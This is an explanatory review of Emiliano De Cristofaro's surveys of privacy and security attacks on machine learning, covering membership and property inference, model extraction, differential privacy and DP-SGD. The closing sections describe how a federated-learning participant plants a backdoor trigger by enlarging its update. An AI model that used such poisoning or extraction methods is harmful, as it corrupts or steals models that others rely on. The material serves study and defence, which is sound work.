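# Emiliano De Cristofaro on security and privacy risks in machine learning

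## The surveys and the concepts behind them

Researchers who study privacy in machine learning ask what outsiders can learn from a trained model about the data behind it. Companies, hospitals and governments train models on records that people would not want published, then let others query those models. A model leaks private information if a user can work out whose records it was trained on or what those records contained. A related risk is that a competitor can copy the model itself, which may be valuable property, by sending it enough queries.

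Emiliano De Cristofaro has surveyed the security and privacy risks of machine learning and contributed attacks to the field. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Irvine, in 2011, worked at Xerox's PARC laboratory, and spent 2013 to 2023 at University College London (UCL), where he headed the information security group. He is now a professor at the University of California, Riverside, where he leads the SPA Lab research group. According to his January 2026 curriculum vitae, he was also a technology adviser to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, from May 2019 to May 2022. He sat on its Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who answered the regulator's questions about new technologies (ICO, *Terms of reference*, 2021).

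De Cristofaro's main survey, *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (March 2020), reviews the known ways of extracting private information from models, the defences against them and the open problems. Two of the attacks it describes, one on generative models and one on federated learning, are partly his own work, so in places he is assessing his own research. A magazine version, *A Critical Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2021), followed in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. According to its abstract, it covers adversarial models, attacks that leak sensitive information, and open problems. De Cristofaro's *Synthetic Data* (2023), which the same magazine printed in 2024, surveys artificial records that organisations sample from a model of their real data and release in place of it. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023) also wrote a broader guide, *Security and Privacy of AI*, for the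 Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, a British reference work. It adds attacks on a model's behaviour and repeats much of the 2020 survey's text on privacy, including its main judgements.

### Training, selling and sharing models

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. De Cristofaro writes it as h_θ(x), where x is an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and θ is the list of parameters. In the most common kind of training, developers supply examples with known answers and use a "loss" to measure how far the model's predictions are from those answers. They reduce the loss by stochastic gradient descent, in which they pick a small batch of examples, calculate the gradient (the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest), move the parameters a little the opposite way, and repeat. Once training ends, θ stays fixed and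 the model makes predictions on new inputs. A classifier usually returns a probability for each class, such as 93% cat and 7% dog for a photograph. A generative model learns the distribution of the data and produces new samples from it, such as a picture of an imaginary cat.

A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does better on them than on new examples from the same population. Developers check for this with a separate test set, because an overfitted model predicts badly in use. Overfitting is also a privacy problem, because if a model is noticeably more confident about its training records, an outsider can use that to pick them out.

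Cloud providers sell access to models as a service. A customer uploads data, the provider trains a model, and users send it inputs and pay per query. De Cristofaro put the price of a typical image classifier at $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so an attacker could send 100,000 queries for $100 to $1,000. Some providers let customers download the model, but more often they keep it on their own servers and return only the predicted label and a confidence score.

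Federated learning spreads training over many participants. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from data on people's phones that was too private or too large to collect. Each phone trains the shared model on its own data and returns only an update to the parameters. A server then combines the updates and sends out the new model for another round. Communication is the main constraint, and McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with ordinary synchronised training. Google has used the approach on millions of devices, for instance to predict the next word on a phone's keyboard. The raw data stay on the phone, but each update sent to the server is computed from them.

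### Who attacks, and what they learn

A defence can only be judged against a particular attacker, so De Cristofaro begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and do. Black-box attackers learn about the model only by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. White-box attackers have some information about the model or its training data, which can range from every parameter to only a summary of the data. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro later replaced these two categories with zero, partial and perfect knowledge, although their definition of "perfect" still requires only "some information".

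The threat model also includes when the attack happens. In the training phase, the attacker tries to learn about the model or its data during training, and may build a substitute model to prepare for the real attack. In the inference phase, the attacker collects evidence from the finished model's predictions. A customer who attacks a prediction service is a black-box attacker in the inference phase. A hospital that attacks a federated project it has joined is a white-box attacker in the training phase, because it sees the parameters in every round.

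Such a hospital might be passive, following the procedure and analysing the updates it receives, or active, departing from the procedure. An active hospital might, for example, attach an extra classifier to its own copy of the model, so that training also pushes the shared parameters towards separating records with the trait that interests the attacker from those without it.

De Cristofaro then sorts attacks into three groups according to what they expose.

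**Members of the population.** These attacks reveal something about people to whom the model applies, whether or not their records helped train it. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's output to infer a sensitive input, such as a patient's genetic marker, or to construct a typical example of a class. De Cristofaro doubts that anyone can always prevent this. If training uncovers a strong correlation between visible features and a genetic disease, anyone who knows of it can guess at a stranger's genes. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard, that a model should reveal no more about an input than one would know without it. Later work on differential privacy showed that no useful model can meet this standard.

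**Members of the training set.** Privacy leakage here is what the model reveals about these people beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the population. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. Property inference means learning something that is true of part of the training data but not of the class that the model is learning. For example, if Bob's photographs help train a gender classifier, an attacker who discovers that Alice appears in some of them has carried out property inference, because her presence has nothing to do with recognising gender.

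**The model's parameters.** In model extraction, an attacker with query access reconstructs the model or a near equivalent. De Cristofaro distinguishes this from functionality stealing, in which the attacker only wants a knock-off that does the same job. Both attacks reduce the revenue of a pay-per-query service. Owners of spam or fraud filters also have to worry about evasion, because people who know how a filter works can often get past it.

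The line between the population and the training set is the most contestable part of this scheme, and much of the survey's later argument depends on it. In *Privacy and Machine Learning*, a set of undated lecture slides, De Cristofaro takes the view that a useful model should reveal something about the population its data came from, and that an attacker who learns this has not breached the privacy of the training data. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a person who refused to contribute data would face the same inference. It does little for someone whose employer uses a model to guess whether they have a disease, but removing that person's record would not help either. The remedy has to be deciding which models people may build and use.

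The 2020 survey leaves out two large families of attack. De Cristofaro excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a trained model produces wrong outputs, and does not cover poisoning, where an attacker alters training data or updates so that the resulting model misbehaves. Both target a model's behavior, while his subject is the information a model leaks. In the survey's threat model, the training-phase attacker only tries to learn information, whereas the one that Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe in 2023 may also change the data.

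### Confidentiality and privacy

De Cristofaro distinguishes confidentiality from privacy, which people often confuse when they hear that a system encrypts its data. Confidentiality means hiding chosen information, such as the training data or the parameters, from other parties. Privacy, in his usage, means protection against what an attacker can infer from interacting with the system as its designers intended.

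Take a clinic that wants another company's model to read a scan. Encryption can prevent the company from seeing the scan and the clinic from seeing the parameters, so both have confidentiality. The clinic still receives the diagnosis, which is the whole purpose of the exercise, and a long series of diagnoses may show whose scans trained the model. Three kinds of technology provide confidentiality of this sort:

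- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input hidden from the others.
- Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data that remain encrypted, without the secret key.
- Trusted execution environments, such as Intel SGX, are protected areas of a processor that isolate sensitive code and attest that it ran correctly. They are faster than pure cryptography by several orders of magnitude.

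Federated learning illustrates the distinction. De Cristofaro describes a protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues in which participants encrypt their updates so that the server recovers only the sum, and no one can inspect a single participant's update. But the sum goes into the shared model, and the encryption doesn't limit what someone can infer from that model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does set such a limit. It applies to a randomised procedure A, which might publish a statistic or train a model. Let D and D' be two datasets that differ in at most one record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. De Cristofaro gives the standard definition: A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D' and S,

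Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D') in S] + δ

Under differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor, plus a small allowance. Epsilon (ε) sets the factor, and a smaller value gives a stronger guarantee. Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails.

Because ε is an exponent, its values are easy to misread. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.69, the factor e^ε is about 2, so including a record can at most double the probability of any output. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so including a record could raise an output's probability from one in a million to about 2%.

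The same arithmetic limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and thinks the target's record is as likely to be in the data as not. When the attacker sees the output, Bayes' rule multiplies those even odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which cannot exceed e^ε. The attacker can then be at most about 67% sure that the record is in the data when ε = 0.69, and at most 99.995% sure when ε = 10. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them, which is one reason Cavallaro and De Cristofaro call it unclear what ε means in practice or how to set it.

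One achieves the guarantee by adding random noise in proportion to the procedure's sensitivity, which is the most that a single record can change the result. If a hospital publishes the number of its patients with diabetes, one patient changes the count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε is enough. This distribution has a sharp peak with exponential tails on both sides, and moving the peak by 1 changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

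De Cristofaro's slides set out two properties that make differential privacy practical. Post-processing means that nothing done later to a private output can weaken its guarantee, unless it uses the original data again. Composition means that k procedures that each satisfy ε-differential privacy together satisfy kε-differential privacy, so an organisation can keep a running privacy budget.

The definition above protects one record, but a participant in federated learning may hold thousands. Participant-level differential privacy hides everything a participant contributes, which is a much stronger requirement. Neither version hides facts about the population. Differential privacy is meant to keep a person's risk the same whether or not her data are included, so it makes the same distinction as De Cristofaro between learning about a population and learning about the individuals in the training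 data.

### One step of DP-SGD

Sensitivity is obvious for a count, but it is very hard to say how far one record could move a neural network's final parameters. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the method now known as DP-SGD, which avoids this problem by limiting the size of the gradients and adding noise to them. This is enough because the training data affect the parameters only through the gradients. De Cristofaro calls the method noisy SGD and pairs it with an alternative, PATE, in which "teacher" models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the answers from which a "student" model learns, with noise added to the votes.

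*Adversary Instantiation* (2021) has the whole update in one line. With n examples in the batch, g_i for the gradient of example i, η for the learning rate and Z for the noise, it reads:

new θ = θ − η × [(1/n) × Σ clip(g_i) + Z]

Take a toy model with two parameters and a batch of two records.

1. The algorithm draws the batch at random and calculates a separate gradient for each record, say (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). Their lengths are 5 and 0.5.
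2. It clips any gradient longer than a threshold C. With C = 1, the first shrinks to (0.6, 0.8) and the second stays as it is.
3. It averages the clipped gradients, which gives (0.45, 0.6).
4. It adds Gaussian noise whose scale is proportional to C. If the draw happens to be (−0.10, 0.05), the result is (0.35, 0.65).
5. It moves the parameters against that noisy gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, they change by (−0.035, −0.065).

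Without clipping, the first record would have supplied ten elevenths of the average, and a more unusual record could have supplied even more. With clipping, no record can add a vector longer than 1 to the sum, and the noise is scaled to mask a contribution of that size. Each record's gradient must be clipped before averaging. Developers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and clipping the average is usually enough for those purposes, but it would not limit how much each person's record contributes to the average.

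Training repeats this step many times, and each repetition uses some of the budget. Adding up ε across the steps soon gives a total too large to be useful. For example, 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 add up to ε = 100. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* therefore includes the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss over the whole run and gives a much tighter total. According to *Adversary Instantiation*, this method can prove values of ε below 10 for the same algorithm, and later work has tightened the analysis further.

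DP-SGD reduces accuracy because clipping distorts gradients, especially those of unusual records, and the noise alters every update. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD often degrades a model's performance significantly, and that the results depend heavily on the clipping threshold, the amount of noise, the learning rate and the batch size.

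## Inferring what was in the training data

DP-SGD lowers a model's accuracy, and whether that loss is justified depends on how much the model would leak about its training data if it were trained without noise. Researchers have mostly tried to measure this leakage with membership inference.

### Shadow models

De Cristofaro credits *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) with the first such attack on black-box models. The attacker sees only the model's confidence in each class. A high score for a record does little by itself to prove that the record was in the training data, because the attacker doesn't know how confident the model would have been without training on it. The attacker therefore builds imitations of the target, called shadow models, and chooses their training data.

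1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data. They can be real records from a similar source, records sampled from population statistics, or synthetic ones that the attacker makes by altering a random record until the target confidently assigns it to a class.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different samples of these records, using the same algorithm or cloud service that produced the target.
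3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of others, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. These labelled answers train an attack model to tell the two groups apart. Each class gets its own attack model, since patterns of confidence differ between classes. (De Cristofaro's survey describes one shadow model per class, which is a slip.)
5. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target and gives the answer to the attack model, which returns "in" or "out".

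Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on the purchase histories of 10,000 shoppers. Half the test records were members of the training set, so guessing would be right half the time. In the median class, 94% of the records the attack flagged on Google's model were members, compared with 74% on Amazon's with default settings, and the attack missed almost no members. With purely synthetic shadow data, the figure for Google's model was still 90%. On a Google model trained on Texas hospital stays, the figure was above 70% for half the classes.

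Overfitting explains much of this leakage. Google's service also produced a model of people's movements that was right about every training record but only 66% of new ones, and customers had no setting to correct the overfitting. The hospital model had a smaller gap, with 66% accuracy on training records and 51% on new ones, but it still leaked information about its training data.

### Why membership matters

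De Cristofaro gives three reasons to care about membership in a training set. The simplest is that membership can itself be sensitive. De Cristofaro's undated slides, *Membership and Property Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a smoker will get cancer. Anyone whose record helped train it is presumably a smoker. A model trained on a database of criminals would expose the people in that database in the same way.

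He also treats a successful attack as a sign of wider leakage. If an attacker can tell which records a model was trained on, the model has retained some information about individuals, and the attacker may then profile them or infer other traits.

The third reason is that membership inference can serve the public. A regulator could use it to support a suspicion that a company trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, or for a purpose other than the one it collected the data for. De Cristofaro mentions DeepMind, which used British patients' records for purposes beyond their direct care.

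He concluded in a 2020 survey that these attacks "are a real problem" and should at least make people question whether to deploy a model trained on sensitive data. He conceded that the effect on deployed systems was hard to judge because there were no case studies of harm to actual users.

### LOGAN and generative models

A generative model that returns only images gives an attacker no confidence scores. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), which De Cristofaro co-wrote, gets a substitute for them from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the training set or the generator. If the GAN overfits, the discriminator scores its training images higher than other real images.

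In the white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the target's discriminator and uses it to score every candidate image. The attacker then labels the top n images as members of the training set, where n is the size of that set, which the attacker is assumed to know. In the black-box attack, the attacker requests a large number of samples from the target, trains a second GAN on them, and uses that GAN's discriminator instead.

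Hayes and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces, small pictures of objects (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and retina scans from people with diabetes. These are the best results, as the share of named images that were members:

| Attacker | Faces | Objects | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Black-box, no other knowledge | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Black-box, some members and non-members known | 60% | 58% | 81% |
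| Random guess | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The white-box attack is less of a practical threat than its figures suggest, because a company needs only the generator to produce images. An attacker would normally get the discriminator through a leak or from a device that stores the whole model. On faces, the plain black-box attack did about four times better than guessing, but on the medical images, where membership matters most, it barely beat chance. The 81% figure came from an attacker who already knew 30% of the training set and 30% of the other images.

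Results also varied with the model. The white-box attack reached only 19% on the object pictures against BEGAN, a GAN that overfitted less but still produced good samples. The plain black-box attack is fairly cheap to run, since Hayes and colleagues estimated that it took $2,352 in queries and about 42 minutes of computing.

### The objection to model inversion

Some well-known attacks produce an image without showing that any particular record was in the data. Fredrikson and colleagues, who introduced model inversion, adjusted an image step by step to raise a face recogniser's confidence that it showed a given person, until a recognisable face appeared. Hitaj and colleagues later showed that a participant in collaborative training could use a GAN to generate typical members of a class.

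De Cristofaro accepts that the attacks work but disputes what they mean. The output resembles the training images only when all the images in a class look alike, as with handwritten nines or photographs of one person. When he and his co-authors ran a GAN attack on a gender classifier, the attack produced a generic female face, from which nobody could tell whether a particular woman's photograph had been in the training data. He argues that this "simply shows that machine learning works as it should", because a classifier must contain information about what a class looks like to recognise it.

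The argument is convincing for a gender classifier but weaker for a face recogniser. By his test, a model breaches training-set privacy if it reveals more about the people in the data than about everyone else. The generic face from a gender classifier describes a woman equally well whether or not her photographs were in the training data. But a face recogniser trained without them has no class for her, so nobody can reconstruct her face from it. Her participation therefore exposes her, which is the kind of harm his definition is meant to catch. The survey allows an exception where the training sample makes up the whole class, but calls this "pathological overfitting", even though a face recogniser has one class per person by design.

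### Property inference

De Cristofaro was dissatisfied with model inversion, so he looked for leaks that the model's task did not make necessary. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song et al., 2018), which he also co-authored, reports some.

Suppose Bob and an attacker are jointly training a gender classifier, and the attacker wants to know whether the people in Bob's photographs wear glasses. After each round, the attacker compares the new shared model with the previous one and subtracts their own contribution, which leaves Bob's update. The attacker has other photographs of people with and without glasses, and calculates the update each group would have produced at that stage. The attacker then trains a second classifier on these updates and uses it to predict whether Bob's update came from photographs of people with glasses.

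This works because a neural network learns more than its task requires. When Melis and colleagues plotted a gender classifier's internal representations, the lower layers grouped faces by race, and only the top layer grouped them by gender. The updates contain traces of all these features.

They report results as AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to a random batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With two participants and gender as the main task, the attack's AUC was 1.0 for sunglasses and 0.94 for ordinary glasses. In the data, sunglasses were almost uncorrelated with gender (−0.025), and ordinary glasses were weakly correlated with it (0.157).

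The set-up made the attack easier because in half of Bob's batches everyone had the property. The attack was harder on mixed batches, but when one person appeared in half of a batch's photographs, the AUC was still above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. The attack could also show when a person began to appear in the data, which might reveal a new relationship. On reviews of doctors, it identified the doctor's specialty almost perfectly.

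More participants make the attack harder, because the attacker sees only the sum of everyone else's updates. In tests with two other pairs of tasks, one of which was detecting sunglasses through a smile classifier, the AUC was about 0.8 with 12 participants and fell as more were added. The attack could still identify some review writers among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. In a harder version, where each participant trained on all its data before sharing anything, the attack detected two people's faces but failed on two others. Even when the attack succeeds in a larger group, the attacker may not know whose data had the property.

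A consortium of five hospitals is therefore at greater risk than a keyboard app with millions of users. In 2020, De Cristofaro knew of no other attack that met his definition, and he left open whether one could work outside collaborative learning.

### How realistic are the attacks?

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the danger. He worries that European regulators treat releasing a model as if it were as risky as releasing its training data, and so push developers towards defences that ruin accuracy.

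His main argument concerns what membership can prove. Suppose Alice knows her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode, and finds a matching record in a training set. Unless the set covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the set does cover everyone, Alice already knows that he is in it. She might still learn his income, but only if all the matching records show similar incomes.

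This is a good reply if the attacker knows only a few facts about Neil. But De Cristofaro's definition gives the attacker Neil's exact record, and nobody else is likely to share his photograph or genome. The attacker also doesn't need to be certain to cause harm. An insurer who is 90% sure that Neil was in a study of heart patients can act on that. Domingo-Ferrer himself accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the training set has the disease.

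However, his argument points to a limit that the survey doesn't cover. An attacker who already has Neil's complete medical file gains little from learning that it was used to train a medical model. The attack is most harmful when the record is innocuous by itself but its presence in the dataset is damaging, as with an ordinary photograph in a database of criminals.

Domingo-Ferrer also sets four conditions for a serious attack: the target model must not be overfitted, it must be competitively accurate, and the attack must be reliable and computationally practical. He reports that none of the many attacks he and two colleagues reviewed met all four, although he cites a manuscript they had only submitted for publication. The first condition is fair to a well-run laboratory but too generous to the industry as a whole, since Google once sold overfitted models by default.

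The two men disagree less about property inference than it seems. Domingo-Ferrer uses the term for facts about a whole dataset, such as whether it consists mainly of white men, and says these rarely expose an individual. He makes an exception for federated learning when a participant's data concern only one or a few people, which is close to the case of Bob's photographs.

Reliability is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an attack flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members. On a balanced test with 1,000 of each, it flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so 60% of its flags are correct. But if only 1% of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 60 of the 100 members and 3,960 of the 9,900 non-members. Only about 1.5% of its flags are then correct, compared with 1% if it had flagged every candidate.

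Strong attacks also become less reliable when few candidates are members. If the attack on Google's shopping model flagged every member in a balanced test, and 94% of the records it flagged were members, it must also have flagged about 6% of non-members. If only 1% of candidates were members, roughly 14% of the records it flagged would be members.

An attack's score on a balanced test, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the attack is. An attack that flags only 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members scores about 55%, lower than the 60% attack. But among the same 10,000 candidates, it would flag 10 members and about 10 non-members, so about half the records it flagged would be members. This is why researchers now commonly report how many members an attack catches while wrongly flagging very few non-members, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Membership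 Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*. Wang and colleagues also found that three leading attacks on the same kind of image model caught largely different members, so one attack may catch a record that another misses.

So De Cristofaro's claim holds for small or overfitted models trained on sensitive records, especially when the attacker has good reason to suspect that a particular person's record was used. This does not mean that an outsider can search a large population and pick out the people whose records were in the training data.

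### Language models

The survey appeared before large language models were widely used, and membership inference has not transferred well to them. Early attacks often did no better than guessing, but they were also weak, because strong attacks require the attacker to train many comparison models and language models are expensive to train. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained these comparison models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. Jamie Hayes was also the first author of LOGAN, but De Cristofaro was not involved in the 2025 paper.

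The researchers trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on web text and used an attack called LiRA. For each text, LiRA compares models that trained on it with models that did not, and checks which group's error on the text is closer to that of the model under attack. When a model saw each text once and the amount of text was matched to the model's size, as developers typically do, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Departing from those conditions could strengthen the attack. The AUC reached 0.753 for a model trained once on about a seventh of the recommended amount of text, and 0.797 for one that went through its data ten times.

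Half of the candidate texts were members of the training data, as were 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack on one model ranked highest. That is better than chance, but if only 1% of the candidates had been members, only about 2.4% of the texts above the same cut-off would have been. The models tested are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the results do not extrapolate simply to larger models. Risk rose with model size when the amount of training data stayed fixed, but not when the data grew along with the model.

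In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Domingo-Ferrer cites work by Duan and colleagues showing that fine-tuned language models are far more vulnerable than models that have had only their initial training. This matters for companies that fine-tune a general model on their own customers' records.

Hayes and colleagues also weaken De Cristofaro's second reason for caring about membership, that it signals wider leakage. They checked whether an attacker could extract any of the 713 correctly identified texts by getting the model to reproduce them. None could be extracted with any meaningful probability, and even the most exposed one would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Across the texts they examined, vulnerability to membership inference did not predict vulnerability to extraction, so a developer who tests only for membership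 could miss text that the model will reproduce.

In 2020, the only examples of unintended extraction from language models that the survey could cite involved strings of digits that Carlini and colleagues had planted in the training text. Domingo-Ferrer objects that random strings are outliers and make memorisation look worse than it is. But in the same experiments, Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation began early in training and that the usual remedies for overfitting did not stop it. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues went beyond planted strings and reported extracting pieces of copyrighted books from language models that anyone can download.

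Extraction of this kind avoids the base-rate problem because a long passage that matches a published book word for word is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Anyone can also check the passage against the book. Private text is harder to verify. As Domingo-Ferrer points out, an attacker who has never seen the training data has no objective way to tell a recovered record from one the model made up.

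## Model extraction and data poisoning

Some attackers want the model itself rather than information about the people in its training data. When a company charges for each query, every answer it returns reveals a little about how the model works. An attacker can use those answers to recover the model's parameters or train an imitation.

### Recovering the parameters

De Cristofaro traces model extraction to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Most prediction services at the time returned a precise confidence value with each label. For many kinds of model, that value comes from a known formula, so each query gives the attacker an equation in the model's unknown parameters.

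Logistic regression is the simplest case. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and β is the bias. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is a linear equation. There are d weights and one bias to find, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough.

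Take a model with two inputs:

1. At (0, 0) the model returns 0.269. The logarithm of 0.269/0.731 is −1, and the weights play no part because both inputs are zero. The bias is therefore −1.
2. At (1, 0) it returns 0.731, which gives 1. The first weight plus the bias equals 1, so the first weight is 2.
3. At (0, 1) it returns 0.119, which gives −2. The second weight is therefore −1.

An attacker would need 1,001 queries to recover an entire model with 1,000 inputs. The queries would cost about $1 to $10 at the prices De Cristofaro quotes for image classification.

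Rounding makes this harder because each rounded answer could stand for a range of exact values. If the service rounded to one decimal place, the three answers would be 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1. The first weight could then be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.2, and the second from about −2.3 to −0.6. The attacker would need more queries to narrow these ranges.

If a model returns only labels, each answer shows only which side of the decision boundary an input falls on. The attacker has to search for the boundary, for example by repeatedly halving the distance between an input labelled "yes" and one labelled "no". Even knowing the exact boundary would not reveal the model's probabilities, because doubling the weights and the bias would change the probabilities but none of the labels. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that the attacks Tramèr and colleagues designed for services that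 omit confidence values need up to 100 times more queries than solving equations.

Equation-solving also works on neural networks, although the attacker may get only a good approximation of the model. It fails on decision trees, because they don't calculate a smooth function of the input. For those, an attacker can use the confidence values to help tell one path through the tree from another. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated extraction on commercial services from Amazon and BigML.

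### Knock-off models

An attacker who only wants a competing product can copy a model's behaviour without recovering its parameters. De Cristofaro gives the example of Orekondy and colleagues, who sent images to a black-box classifier, collected its predictions, and trained their own network on the pairs. Withholding confidence values is a weaker defence against this attack, because an image with only a predicted label can still be used for training.

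Developers of language models are now arguing over a similar practice called distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. As in a knock-off attack, the developer doesn't need to see the stronger model's parameters. The Next Web (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

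However, a knock-off classifier replaces one product at one task, whereas a language model developer can add a rival's outputs to the training of a general model that is already capable. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) reported that an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is also common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. The owner of a classifier can hide the confidence scores and still sell predictions, but the owner of a language model has to provide the text that makes up the product.

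### Stealing and overfitting

Researchers had mostly studied model theft separately from attacks on training data. In *ML-Doctor* (2021), Liu, Wen, De Cristofaro and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on the same models: membership inference, model inversion, model stealing and attribute inference, which predicts an unrelated trait of a record, such as a person's sex, from the model's internal representation of it. They trained five network architectures on each of four image datasets, producing 20 target models. Two datasets contained faces, one contained grey-scale pictures of clothes, and one, STL10, contained animals and vehicles.

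Liu and colleagues' stealing attack is closer to imitating the target model than to recovering its parameters. The attacker knows the target's architecture, queries it with similar images, and trains a copy on the probabilities it returns. They measured success by agreement, the share of test images on which the copy and the target make the same prediction. With the ResNet18 architecture, agreement was 93% on the clothing images but only 52% on STL10.

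Membership inference showed the opposite pattern, working best on STL10 and worst on the clothes. Across the target models, its accuracy correlated negatively with agreement (−0.821). Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. All 20 models classified every training image correctly, but their accuracy on new images was about 90% for clothes and only 52% to 59% for STL10. Overfitting helps membership inference but makes a model harder to copy, because much of the model's behaviour depends on images the attacker doesn't have.

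The correlation is limited evidence because the 20 models came from only four datasets, which differ in many ways besides how much the models trained on them overfit. Varying the length of training on the two face datasets gives better evidence. As training increased from 10 to 100 passes through the data, membership inference became more effective and model stealing became less effective.

Measures that reduce overfitting protect the training data but can make the model easier to steal, so a model's owner may have to choose between the two protections. When Liu and colleagues trained a small network with DP-SGD, membership inference fell to roughly chance on most datasets. The stolen model's agreement with the original fell from 66% to about 50% on STL10, hardly changed on the clothing dataset, and rose from 80% to 90% on one of the face datasets.

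### Planting a backdoor in federated learning

De Cristofaro has also studied poisoning in experiments. If a poisoner only wants to make a model worse, its operators can notice by checking accuracy. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger.

Federated learning is vulnerable to poisoning because the server never sees participants' data. A malicious participant can train their copy of the shared model on ordinary examples along with some that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. They then enlarge the update they send back so that averaging it with everyone else's doesn't dilute the backdoor. This works best late in training, when honest participants make only small changes.

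In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro tested several backdoors. One made a model classify any handwritten digit with a single white pixel in the corner as a zero. Another made an image classifier label red cars as cats, without the attacker having to alter any image. With no defence, the pixel backdoor worked on 88% of the images with the added pixel, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 94% to 92%.

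That test favored the attacker. The server used 24 of the 2,400 participants in each of 300 rounds, and the researchers made sure that one of the 24 was always malicious. If the server chose at random, a lone attacker would take part in only about three rounds. It would take about 100 malicious participants to average one per round.

### Local and central differential privacy

Naseri and colleagues tested whether two versions of differential privacy could stop both backdoors and privacy attacks. In local differential privacy, each participant uses DP-SGD on their own data before sending an update, which protects individual records. In central differential privacy, the server limits the size of each participant's update and adds noise to the combined result. This protects everything a participant contributes, but participants have to trust the server. The same ε value, such as 3, means different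 things in the two versions.

They also tested two simpler defences from earlier work. Norm bounding only limits the size of updates, and "weak DP" adds a little noise as well, but too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. These are the results for the pixel backdoor:

| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm bound of 5 | 37% | about 90% |
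| Norm bound of 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Weak DP | 16% | about 90% |
| Local, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy stops backdoors better than simpler defences do, but their results only partly support this. At ε = 3, both the local and central versions beat weak DP and the looser norm bound. However, the tighter norm bound beat the local version and nearly matched the central one, and it reduced accuracy far less. Someone who cared only about backdoors in this setting would have little reason to choose differential privacy.

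Local differential privacy also relies on attackers to add noise to their own updates, which they have no reason to do. When the attackers in these experiments skipped that step and everyone else complied, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. The noise and clipping limited honest participants' influence on the model, so the attackers had more. Under central differential privacy, the server applies the noise and clipping, so attackers can't opt out.

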